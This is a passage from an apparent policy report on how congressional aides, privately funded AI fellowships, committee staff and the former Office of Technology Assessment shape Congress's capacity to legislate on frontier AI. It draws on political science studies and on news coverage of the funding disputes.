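T is the combined skill of a member's aides, and M is the member's own skill. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the two add up, so good aides can fully make up for a weak member. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the two multiply. Kao and Ji estimate ρ at 0.13, which is close to multiplication. Members and aides are therefore complements, meaning each contributes more when the other is good.

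A simple Cobb-Douglas function sets output equal to the square root of member skill times staff skill. The units here are invented.

| Member's skill | Output with staff skill of 4 | Output with staff skill of 9 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

In the table, better staff raise both members' output by half, which is 3 units for the stronger member but only 1 for the weaker. If member and staff skill simply added together, both members would gain the same amount. Someone with one excellent aide to place should therefore look for a strong member. Replacing the weak member with the strong one adds 4 units if the staff are mediocre and 6 if they are good, so electing a better member raises output more when good staff are available.

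"Skill" in this model partly means inclination. Kao and Ji note that a member who prefers helping constituents or overseeing agencies will look unproductive, however capable they are. An elected champion would score well on AI just by caring about it. So the result fits the earlier example of an office with 100 hours, where staff time was multiplied by the member's priorities.

Within a team of aides, ρ is 0.79, so their skills nearly add up, and several decent aides can produce about as many bills as one outstanding aide. That figure is an average across all subjects and may not hold for a frontier AI bill, where five generalists who have never seen a safety test may not match one person who has run such tests.

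Offices already seem to match aides and members fairly well. Kao and Ji tested roughly 10 million possible swaps of legislative aides between offices and found only 897 that would leave both offices better off. Randomly reshuffling the aides always produced more of these swaps. A placement programme probably can't achieve much by moving existing aides between offices, and would do better to bring in people Congress doesn't already have.

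### Scoring legislators by how far their bills get

A raw count of bills gives a bill to name a post office the same weight as a bill to regulate AI. The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, who run the Center for Effective Lawmaking, developed the Legislative Effectiveness Score to fix this. It counts how many of the bills a member sponsored reached each of five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the House and enactment. Members get more credit for later stages and for more important bills. A "substantive and significant" bill counts twice as much as an ordinary bill, and a commemorative bill counts a fifth as much as an ordinary one. The average score in each Congress is 1, and an extra point is roughly equivalent to getting one more significant bill enacted.

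A bill counts as significant mainly if it gets enough coverage in *Congressional Quarterly*, a news service that follows Congress, and nobody checks how well it is drafted. If the hypothetical testing bill became law with all four of its faulty clauses, its sponsor would get as much credit as for a sound version, and more than for a sound version that died in committee.

Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in their study for the centre, *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, that the score also misses amendments, behind-the-scenes work and obstruction. An aide who spent a month getting the definition of "developer" fixed in another member's bill would add nothing to their own boss's score.

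Kao and Ji's estimates for this score are less settled than those for bills. Aides account for about 40% of the gap between offices in the linear model, 50% to 60% in the study of moves over time, and 29% in the Bayesian model. For "important bills", an appendix table gives 14%, with a margin of error that includes zero. Aides probably affect more than just trivial bills, but it is hard to say how much.

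### Experience helps some offices more than others

Crosson and colleagues asked whether members become more effective when their legislative aides have more years of experience in Congress. They mostly compared each member's effectiveness across Congresses between 1997 and 2013, so that lasting differences between members in talent or ambition wouldn't distort the result. For the average member, the aides' combined experience made no statistically significant difference.

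Staff experience did help committee chairs and members in their first two terms. Five more years of combined staff experience was associated with a score about 14% higher for chairs and 11% higher for first-term members. Because chairs average 4.66 and first-term members 0.61, that is a gain of about 0.67 points for a chair and 0.07 for a first-term member.

The square-root example would predict similar percentage gains and very different absolute ones. But it doesn't explain why members past their second term who aren't chairs seem to gain so little from their aides' combined experience. Crosson and colleagues suggest that these members have already learned what their aides could teach them, or that most aides leave before they become really useful.

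A single veteran made a clearer difference. Five more years of service by an office's most experienced legislative aide was associated with a 17% higher score (95% confidence interval: 5% to 29%). The difference was about 14% for members who weren't chairs and 36% for chairs. But in 2013–14, the longest-serving legislative aide in an average office had only seven years' experience, and fewer than a quarter of offices had anyone with ten.

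Comparing the same member at different times does not seem to fully answer the objection that keen legislators hire better staff, although Crosson and colleagues think it does. A member can become keener over time, and a veteran aide has more reason to stay with a member whose bills are advancing. The results for new members are weaker evidence still, because they compare different people. A newcomer who hires a veteran aide instead of a campaign worker may have been more serious about legislating from the start.

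Neither the number of legislative aides nor the amount spent on them predicted a higher score. In *Staff recruitment, retention, compensation and benefits; and chair term limits*, a memo to the House committee on modernising Congress, the political scientists Wiseman and Volden therefore advised keeping the most experienced aides and helping new members hire experienced ones. That advice is reasonable, but offices averaged 5.7 legislative aides and most had between four and eight, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen if an office had fifteen.

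Kao and Ji found no detectable benefit from an aide's years in Congress, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both found that experience across the whole staff does little for a typical office, and Kao and Ji didn't test separately for the effect of a single veteran.

Rank also mattered in the Senate. Ommundsen (2023) found in *The Institution's Knowledge* that committees with more experienced senior staff were more effective, while those with more experienced junior staff were less effective. Experience is unlikely to make junior aides worse at their jobs, so committees where people stay in junior posts for years may have other problems, such as a lack of promotion or a quiet agenda.

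All these studies measure experience in years spent in Congress. By that standard, an aide with fifteen years of farm policy work there has far more experience than an engineer who spent a decade testing AI models and joined an office last month. Kao and Ji's closest measure of expertise is the mix of degrees in an office. A more varied mix was associated with slightly more bills, an effect of less than 1% of a standard deviation, but their categories don't separate technical subjects from others. The research gives good reason to pair an AI specialist with someone who knows how to advance a bill, but it doesn't show how much the specialist would add.

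### Do aides change what members stand for?

An aide who affects how many bills a member writes might also affect what the bills say or how the member votes. If an outside funder pays the aide's salary, that influence could be a route to capture.

In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) looked for signs of staff influence by testing whether members who had employed the same aides resembled each other more than their party, seniority, district and other characteristics would predict. They linked two members if an aide had worked for both in the current Congress or the previous two.

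Members linked by senior aides, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors, had slightly more similar effectiveness scores. A one-point rise in linked colleagues' scores predicted a 0.043-point rise in a member's own. When links through legislative assistants and other policy aides were also counted, the figure fell to 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero. Links through senior aides alone made no visible difference to voting records, but when both kinds of aide were counted, linked members voted slightly more alike. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest that senior aides handle negotiations with other offices and party leaders, while policy aides advise on hundreds of individual votes.

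These effects are small, and they show only that linked members are more alike, not that they are better at anything. Similar members might simply hire from each other. To test this, the researchers looked at pairs of members who would later share a senior aide but hadn't yet. They found no clear similarity in effectiveness, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the original one.

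Montgomery and Nyhan assume that aides have a lasting effect on their old office, which is in some tension with Kao and Ji's finding that an aide's effect on output disappears when the aide leaves. Both could be right if the aide who moved keeps the old and new offices in touch.

Such links rarely crossed party lines. Of 12,938 senior and policy aides, fewer than 50 worked for members of both parties. An AI specialist who moves to another member's office will almost certainly spread what they know within one party, which is a drawback for a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate.

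Kao and Ji more directly estimated how far left or right each office's bills were. Members accounted for about 70% of the differences between offices. Within each party, aides seemed to moderate the bills, which would have been about 22% more extreme without them. But most of that effect disappeared when Kao and Ji measured the bills' positions another way. Their estimates of Democratic members' ideology also correlated almost not at all with how those members voted, which makes the details hard to trust.

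On a second scale, meant to capture disputes that don't follow the usual left-right divide, aides accounted for 78% of the differences. Frontier AI may be such an issue, since both parties include supporters and opponents of regulating it. If so, an aide working on AI might have more influence over policy than one working on taxes. But political scientists have never agreed on what this second scale measures, so this is only a possibility.

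### When the House took staff away

The share of the median House office's budget spent on legislative staff gradually fell from 27.1% in 1995–96 to 18.3% in 2013–14, according to *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices* (Crosson, Furnas and colleagues, 2021). Both parties made similar cuts. The paper attributes the decline to party leaders, who took over more of the lawmaking and left ordinary members with less to gain from policy aides. If aides multiply a member's influence, as Kao and Ji's results suggest, these cuts make sense. They also suggest that a general budget increase might mostly pay for press officers.

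It is hard to measure how losing staff affects a member when staff numbers fall slowly across the whole House, because there is no unaffected group for comparison. In 1995, however, some members suddenly lost staff while others did not. Since 1979, certain groups of like-minded representatives, called legislative service organisations, had been able to use House resources to rent offices and hire full-time staff, who gave members tailored information. The new Republican majority abolished these organisations within days of taking over.

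Clarke (2018), in *Congressional capacity and the abolition of legislative service organizations*, compared the leaders of these organizations with similar members of their own party, before and after the abolition. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leaders' average effectiveness score fell from 1.5 to 1.0 while their colleagues' fell from 1.2 to 0.9. The leaders would probably have lost the same 0.3 as their colleagues anyway, so the other 0.2 of their drop is the estimated effect of losing the staff. This method, called difference-in-differences, doesn't require the two groups to start out equally effective, only that their scores would have changed by the same amount if the leaders had kept their staff.

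Clarke found that the leaders became less effective relative to their colleagues. In LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, a plain-language account of the study, Clarke gives the example of the Democratic Study Group, a large liberal faction. Its leaders had been much better than other Democrats at getting bills past committees, but they lost most of that advantage when the group lost its public resources.

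The study comes closer than most to showing that staff cause effectiveness, because the members didn't choose to lose them. But Clarke warns that much else changed in the House in 1995, and anything that hurt faction leaders more than similar colleagues would look like an effect of losing staff. The leaders also lost offices and an organisation that helped them coordinate, so losing staff may not explain the whole effect. The study also covers only the people who ran the groups, not the many members who just read their briefings.

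The groups are an interesting model for AI policy because one team of specialists could serve dozens of members without any of them giving up one of their own 18 staff places. After the groups lost public funding, the Democratic Study Group soon closed, but others, including the Republican Study Committee and the Congressional Black Caucus, adapted. Clarke argues that the loss encouraged a new kind of faction that relies on outside donors and activists for the support that public money used to provide.

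## Outside experts on loan: fellowship programmes

When the House stopped paying for shared specialists in 1995, some of the groups that had employed them turned to private donors. Private donors now also fund the fellowships of many of the technologists who work on AI in Congress.

A fellow costs the office nothing and may bring knowledge that nobody else in the House has. In *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, Irwin (2026) could find no House member who, as of October 2026, directly employed a personal aide to work only on AI, though Moran had begun recruiting one. Any full-time AI specialist already working in a member's office was therefore probably on loan.

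### From application to desk

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that began placing AI and biotechnology experts in 2022. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot described its three-step process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). New fellows first spend about ten weeks in part-time, mostly online training on how policy gets made and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Finally, Horizon pays the fellow for one or two years of full-time work on subjects that the fellow and host agree on.

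By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), but many of them went to federal agencies and think tanks rather than Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in the offices of Republican members of Congress and six in Democrats' offices.

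TechCongress, an older programme, sends all its fellows to Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists for 2026, ten in members' own offices and five on committees. Fellows go through an orientation before they interview with offices. According to America's Future's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellow* (2026), each fellow chooses a placement with the programme and then reports to a senior aide there, such as the legislative director. TechCongress aims to place equal numbers of fellows with the two parties.

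The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run congressional fellowships since 1973. It coordinates the scheme and runs an orientation, while other scientific societies find and pay for most of the fellows. At AGU, a society of earth and space scientists, a committee of former fellows and members with policy experience interviews the finalists and chooses the fellow, according to AGU's *Review Process*. In 2023 AAAS added a separate group of fellows for AI, who spend a year with congressional offices and committees.

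Since 2009 the California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit, has placed scientists and engineers with doctorates in the state legislature for a year at a time, following the AAAS model. State legislators have good reason to want these fellows. Few have as many aides as a member of Congress, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* counted 1,346 AI bills across 48 states in 2026 alone.

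### What fellows do all day

Fellows do much the same work as other aides. They staff hearings, research policy, and write memos and letters. AGU tells applicants that they may also answer constituents' mail, prepare members for floor debates and meet lobbyists. This work is useful experience for an engineer who has never seen a bill amended, but it takes time that a donor may have meant for work on AI.

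The briefs that TechCongress published for 2026 suggest that fellows' time can be spread thinly across many subjects. AI appears in nine of the 15 briefs, five for fellows working with Democrats and four for fellows working with Republicans. One of the nine fellows works on AI and energy, including permits and data centres, another on AI in national security, and a third on AI and the future of work. Only a few, such as the fellow covering AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz, seem likely to work on duties for frontier developers. The brief for the fellow with Representative Matt Van Epps ranges from space and cybersecurity to trade, financial services and education, and doesn't mention AI.

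In the earlier example of an office with 100 hours, adding 40 hours reserved for AI achieved far more than adding 40 general hours. A full-time fellow appears to add reserved hours, but the office can turn them into general hours by giving the fellow the rest of an overworked aide's tasks. A programme that wants AI work done has to agree the brief with the office beforehand, but doing so begins to direct the office's work, which is what the programme's critics fear.

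Terms are also short compared with the life of a bill. TechCongress's 2026 early-career fellows serve from January through October, so a fellow who helped draft a bill in the spring could easily leave before the committee voted on it. Horizon's two-year option comes closer to the length of a Congress. Kao and Ji found that an aide's effect on output disappears in the quarter the aide leaves, so an extra year probably matters a good deal.

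### What a fellow costs

The stipends below come from Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* and TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. The House medians are the Congressional Research Service's figures for 2025.

| Position | Pay at an annual rate |
| --- | --- |
| TechCongress early-career fellow, 2026 | $73,500 |
| Horizon junior fellow, 2026 | $75,000 |
| House legislative assistant, median | $80,110 |
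| TechCongress senior fellow, 2026 | $96,720 |
| Horizon fellow, 2026 | $113,000 |
| House legislative director, median | $122,657 |

An early-career TechCongress fellow receives a total of $61,250 for ten months. Horizon supplements its stipends with $15,000 towards health care, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving, so the direct cost of a full fellow is as much as $134,000 a year. A donor with $1 million could pay for about seven full Horizon fellows for a year, not counting the cost of finding, training and supporting them.

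Horizon has since widened its pay scale. Rutgers University advertised salaries of $78,000 to more than $190,000 for the next cohort, depending on experience. The top of that range is about what a House chief of staff earns. It might attract someone who has run safety tests at a leading developer and would not come for $113,000. But in 2023 Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that a programme attracts people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. A fellow earning $190,000 who stayed as a legislative director at the median salary would take a pay cut of about 35%.

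### Looking for a fellow's hand in a bill

It is hard to connect a fellow with a particular AI bill. The closest to a documented case is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks had a Horizon fellow when he introduced the Act, but his office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. Even if the fellow had written the whole Act, it would be little evidence of how fellows handle a frontier AI bill, because it places obligations on chip sellers and not on developers of AI models.

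A fellow's presence in an office is even weaker evidence of influence on a bill. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft law of nearly 270 pages on frontier models. Trahan had a TechCongress fellow that year, but TechCongress describes that fellow's subject as consumer protection and privacy. Horizon's profile of a fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions "supporting export controls" but doesn't tie the work to a specific clause. A good fellow also has good reason to let the member take credit for the work.

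Evaluations of the programmes mostly count placements and careers. Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, reported in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that Horizon had placed every fellow so far, and that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. It interviewed a number of people who work in policy and several current and former fellows, and the fellows all thought the programme had affected their decision to enter public service. But Founders Pledge considered it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, so some would have got there anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

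None of this measures whether the laws got better. Researchers can come closer to measuring this by giving expert help to randomly chosen legislators and comparing them with the rest.

### What random assignment can show

The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran such a test in a state legislature and reported it in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). Legislative staff chose at random which legislators would receive research about pending bills, and those who received it were more likely to cosponsor the bills. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be due to keener legislators seeking out more information.

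In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Max Crowley and colleagues tested a programme closer to a fellowship, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. They asked congressional offices what they were working on in child and family policy, then trained researchers who studied those subjects to work with policymakers and put them in touch with the offices. They randomly assigned 96 offices to the programme or a comparison group. Afterwards, staff in the programme's offices placed more value on research as a way of understanding issues, and their members introduced about 23% more bills that referred to research evidence.

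Both experiments are good evidence that legislators use expert help when they get it, but the help was much lighter than a fellowship. A researcher who takes part in a few meetings can correct a mistake about child welfare, but isn't there to rewrite a definition after the committee's lawyer objects to it. A fellow does both, and so might have a much larger effect. On the other hand, the researchers in Crowley's trial could draw on decades of studies, while an AI fellow often has to advise on unsettled questions, such as which tests would reveal a dangerous ability.

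The outcomes also don't measure whether a bill is sound. Cosponsoring a bill requires only a signature, and a bill can cite ten studies in its opening findings and still define "developer" so broadly that it covers a hospital. The legislators in Zelizer's study backed more of the bills they had read about, but those bills may have been good or bad.

Fellowship programmes could run a better test themselves. Zwetsloot has said they are too small to meet the needs of the offices that want help, so a programme could hold a lottery among equally suitable offices and compare winners with losers. The trouble is the numbers. Under the usual statistical conventions, an experiment with n offices in each group has a good chance (80%) of detecting an effect only if it is at least this large, in standard deviations:

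> smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

With TechCongress' 15 fellows and 15 losing offices, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.0 standard deviation or more, enough to lift an average office into roughly the top sixth. Pooling five years of lotteries, with 75 offices in each group, would lower that threshold to about 0.46. That is still a large effect, but a fellow might well have one that large on the quality of AI bills from an office with no AI specialist. Experts who didn't know which offices had won could score the drafts against the four tests of a sound bill.

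With such a lottery, a programme would give up some control over its placements. It might have to send a strong fellow to a junior member even though Kao and Ji's results suggest that a committee chair who also wanted one would gain more. Programmes may reasonably prefer to have as much influence as they can now rather than measure it. But donors who pay for seven fellows without asking for a comparison are relying mostly on testimonials to judge whether the programme works.

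### The row over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) relayed the details in Fortune. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI systems, also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI.

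Critics told Politico that the fellows' network was pushing Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from immediate rules that would constrain technology companies. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which made the suspicion easier to believe. Yet Blumenthal, one of the senators with a fellow, supported licensing AI developers, which would constrain them a great deal. The critics could answer that large developers may welcome a licence their smaller rivals would struggle to get. The example is weak evidence for either side unless we know what Blumenthal's fellow worked on.

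In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AAAS's new group of AI fellows, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. AAAS said the companies provided about 35% of the programme's operating funds and the rest came from scientific foundations, nonprofits and individuals. By contrast, Politico reported, most of AAAS's other technology programmes rely mainly on federal money or scientific foundations.

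Funding from the five companies creates a more direct conflict of interest than funding from Open Philanthropy. Each company sold AI or the chips that run it, and so had money at stake in what Congress decided. Open Philanthropy had a cause, and a funder with a cause can also skew legislation, but it had no earnings that a favourable exemption would increase. Pooling the companies' money with that of foundations at least makes it harder for any one company to claim a particular fellow.

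Zwetsloot replied for Horizon that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start. It had incubated the fellowship and given almost $3 million for the 2022 class because Zwetsloot had no legal organisation of his own, but he had run the programme independently. He said that Horizon takes no policy positions and that its written policy is to refuse money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to obtain a specific policy outcome. He had also found that some fellows from AI companies were quite critical of their former employers because of what they had seen there.

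The Washington Examiner later criticised Horizon for serving effective altruism, a movement many of whose members fear an AI catastrophe and support limits on chip exports to China. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the paper that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to write the rules. These accusations are hard to reconcile, because the chip controls would cost Nvidia sales. A fellow who promoted them would be serving the movement at the expense of part of the industry.

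### Choosing the fellow and directing the work

Once a fellow arrives, the host office is in charge. TechCongress fellows report to a senior aide, and Horizon lets the fellow and the host set the agenda. Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner both say the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 makes it legal for outside organisations to pay fellows. Under the House Ethics Manual, an office may not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsoring organisation, beyond the fellow's own education. There is no public evidence that a programme has told a fellow what to put in an AI bill.

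But a funder doesn't need to give fellows orders if it can influence who gets the job. Suppose a fifth of all qualified technologists think Congress should put catastrophic risk first, but three-fifths of a programme's applicants do, because they heard about the programme from like-minded friends. Even if the programme chose purely on merit, most of the fellows it sent to Congress would hold that view. Horizon says it doesn't screen for ideology, and there is no reason to doubt it, but that wouldn't prevent this imbalance.

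It is unclear how lopsided the real pool is. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic predictions and burdensome AI regulation. A survey of fellows' views before their placements would be more convincing. The matching process offers some protection because an office can turn down anyone it doesn't trust. That protection is weaker if the office can't tell contested technical opinions from settled ones, and this inability may be the reason it wanted a fellow.

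The American Geophysical Union, an AAAS partner society, has scientists with policy experience choose its fellow and pays for the fellow from its own funds. It has its own interests, such as research budgets, but presumably little stake in who inspects AI developers. If societies of computer scientists or statisticians chose and paid for AI fellows in the same way, the selection would be more independent of both the AI companies and the movement that worries about them, although the societies might pick academics who had never tested a frontier model.

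Another approach is to train existing staff, which avoids outside pay. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, runs a fellowship for mid-career aides who already work in Congress or the administration. The legislature still chooses and pays its own staff, but the think tank decides what the fellows learn. Transformer reports that the think tank also co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

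### Following the money after 2023

The donors behind the grants to Horizon in tax records have become harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, supplied $11.8 million of that in 2023. Roughly $17.7 million, or 59% of the total, came through donor-advised funds, which hold money for donors and pay it out on their recommendation. In 2024, these funds accounted for at least 96% of the listed grants.

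A tax filing lists the fund but not the person behind the gift. The money might have come from dozens of new donors, as Horizon's phrase "many donors" would suggest, or from a few people already close to Horizon. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. That rules out the arrangement Politico criticised AAAS for, but a technology executive could still give privately through one of these funds.

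Horizon also funds other fellowship programmes. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, records Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. The TechCongress grant would pay about two and a half of its senior fellows for a year. An office that takes a TechCongress fellow to avoid Horizon's donors may therefore still benefit from their money.

AAAS has made its AI fellowship a regular programme. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) announced that the "rapid response" group had become the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and now accepted direct applications. AAAS also invited nominations from industry. Recruiting from companies is defensible because they have most of the relevant experience, and it is easier to defend if the same companies don't also fund the fellowships.

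Congress could settle much of this with little effort by publishing, for each fellow, the host office, the original source of the money, the last employer and the bills the fellow worked on. Under such a rule, Banks's office would have had to answer the Washington Examiner's question. Other offices could see which clauses deserved a second reading, although they still wouldn't know whether a fellow's advice was sound. Disclosure might also put off some donors who have innocent reasons for wanting privacy.

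### Where fellows go next

TechCongress had placed 123 fellows by the time it opened applications for 2026, and 30 of them, or about 24%, became full-time congressional staff. Horizon says in its advertisement on the jobs site Rise that more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Horizon's includes the State Department, the Pentagon and any other policy job, while TechCongress' counts only people who stayed on Capitol Hill.

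Congressional offices gain the most competence when they hire fellows permanently, because they keep both the fellows' technical knowledge and what they have learned about moving a bill. The Washington Examiner treats these job offers as a way for Horizon to keep its influence after its funding ends. Both can be true, but a former fellow on the House payroll no longer depends on the programme for a salary, and the member can dismiss them. A fellow still looking for a job is in a more awkward position. If the most likely employers are AI companies, or think tanks with the same funders as the fellowship, the fellow has some reason not to offend them while drafting legislation. Ordinary aides who may later become lobbyists face the same problem.

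Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships do good, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But Kosar asked why Congress relies on private money for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Zwetsloot had conceded in 2023 that the government needs this capacity permanently and in-house, and that fellowships are too small to provide it.

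## Permanent expertise: committee staff and support agencies

Congress employs some technical experts of its own, mostly on committees and in its support agencies. No donor pays them, and in principle they can stay long enough to work on a bill through several attempts to pass it. But most members get the experts' knowledge second-hand, and many committee experts can lose their jobs when the majority changes.

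### How a briefing reaches a member

According to Irwin, House committee staff usually prepare technical briefings for the committee's members, and each member's personal aides then interpret them and adjust them to the member's priorities. If a briefing warns that a threshold based on computing power will miss some dangerous models, one aide may present this as a reason to lower the threshold, and another as a reason not to regulate at all. An aide who knows the subject can tell the member that neither conclusion follows automatically, which a generalist may not notice.

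Members outside the relevant committees have less access to these briefings. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has sponsored AI bills, sits on the tax and ethics committees and on a select committee on China, which employs technology specialists but can't mark up bills. This helps explain why Moran is recruiting what appears to be the first personal aide in the House to work only on AI. The aide will start with the new Congress in January 2027 and work alongside the legislative aide who already covers AI. Moran told Irwin that in other offices AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle".

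Moran introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June 2026, months before the recruitment became public, so the member's interest in AI came before the specialist. If the office produces more AI bills in 2027, the new aide may deserve only part of the credit.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so from January the new majority will choose most of the committees' AI experts. A Republican aide who spent two years learning how developers test models may have to look for another job. Congress will keep some expertise, because Democratic aides who worked on the same bills in the minority can move into senior posts. But if a frontier AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, some Republicans will have to trust the technical advice behind it, and they will have fewer experts of their own.

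The long decline in committee staff has been especially steep on some committees that handle science and technology, according to a 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that Congress chartered to advise on government. Hearings also fell by 63% between the Congresses of 1979–80 and 2015–16, which the academy considered another loss of expertise because hearings are one way to learn a subject.

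Committees also choose whom to learn from at hearings. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled records of about 74,000 hearings and 756,000 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They consider how a committee's own capacity, its purpose in holding a hearing and its relations with the executive branch may influence its choice of witnesses. They found that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which outsiders they invite. A committee with good AI staff could use them to find an independent engineer to question a developer's account of its own tests, or to find an expert who agrees with the chair.

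### Why aides learn a subject, or don't

Congress could also train the aides it already has. In *Expertise Acquisition in Congress*, Fong, Lowande and Rauh (2023) asked what makes aides willing to learn. They borrowed labour economists' distinction between skills that many employers will pay for and skills that are useful mainly in the current job. Workers learn widely useful skills at their own expense because they can take them to other jobs. They gain less from skills that only their current employer values, so the employer has to bear some of the cost, for example by giving them time off for a course.

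Treating Congress as a single employer, the researchers derived opposite predictions for the two kinds of skill.

| Situation | Skill in demand elsewhere | Skill useful mainly in Congress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The aide may soon lose the job | Trains more | Trains less |
| The office can easily spare the aide | No difference | Trains more |
| The aide has finished training | Leaves sooner | Stays longer |

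The researchers tested these predictions on courses in overseeing the executive branch, which three nonprofits offered free to aides from 2011 to 2021. Some were seminars about an hour long, and others were two-day boot camps. The researchers matched attendance records to congressional payrolls and looked at members' final terms, when aides' jobs are least secure. In the median office of a defeated member, only 30% of the staff still worked in Congress at the end of the following year, compared with 68% for re-elected members.

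The average office sent about one aide per 40 events, or 0.025 per event. Offices sent 0.015 fewer aides per event in a member's final term than in that member's earlier terms. House aides were more likely to attend when the chamber was on a break, and aides who trained stayed in Congress longer. These findings fit the table's right-hand column. The final-term effect was weaker when the aide's party held the presidency and could offer executive branch jobs where knowledge of oversight is useful.

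Some of these results have other explanations. A member who is about to retire may do less oversight, so the aides have less use for a course whatever their career plans. Aides who already intend to stay may also be the ones who sign up. Neither explanation fits the result for the president's party as well.

Fong and colleagues didn't study AI, but technical knowledge of AI probably belongs in the table's middle column, because AI companies, lobbying firms and think tanks all pay for it. If so, aides will study AI without much encouragement and then leave for better-paid jobs, and Congress would do better to spend money on keeping them than on more courses. Knowing how to turn a safety test into an enforceable duty is less useful outside government, so members may have to give aides working time to learn it. A committee aide who expects to lose their job in January has good reason to study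 AI but much less reason to study legislative drafting.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress once had its own agency of technical experts, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In the 1960s, before OTA existed, committees that oversaw federal research relied on witnesses from the executive branch, who were often the people who would spend the money. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created OTA to give Congress its own early warning of the possible effects of new technologies. OTA produced about 750 studies, background papers and other documents in just over two decades.

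The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes an agency governed by a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, which set policy and appointed the director. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board. A chair could also make a request on behalf of the senior minority member, but ordinary members could not request studies themselves.

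OTA staff usually brought in outside contractors early to help define the question. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), the staff also put experts and interested groups who disagreed on the same advisory panel. After outside reviewers checked the work, OTA gave Congress a report with several options and did not recommend one. OTA's board could ask for a further review from a council made up of ten outside experts and the heads of two other support agencies.

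Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 for most of the agency's last decade, though it also used contractors. OTA's budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, or $33.4 million in 2019 dollars.

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, which lets the board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Each party has six votes, so a subpoena needs support from both. An AI developer that declined to show an aide its internal test results would find it harder to refuse the board. But the Act forbids the office to run laboratories or test facilities. That might prevent it from testing models itself, in which case it would have to rely on contractors or an executive agency.

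OTA took time to win trust. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was alleging that Senator Edward Kennedy was taking over the agency. Some board members had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then stepped back from hiring and choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, tried to keep the agency out of partisan fights. In 1984 OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

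### Why Congress closed it

The new Republican majority cut OTA's funding in 1995, the same year it cut House committee staff by about a third. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, said OTA had done a good job but duplicated other agencies' work. Supporters proposed moving OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and about a third less money, but the proposal failed.

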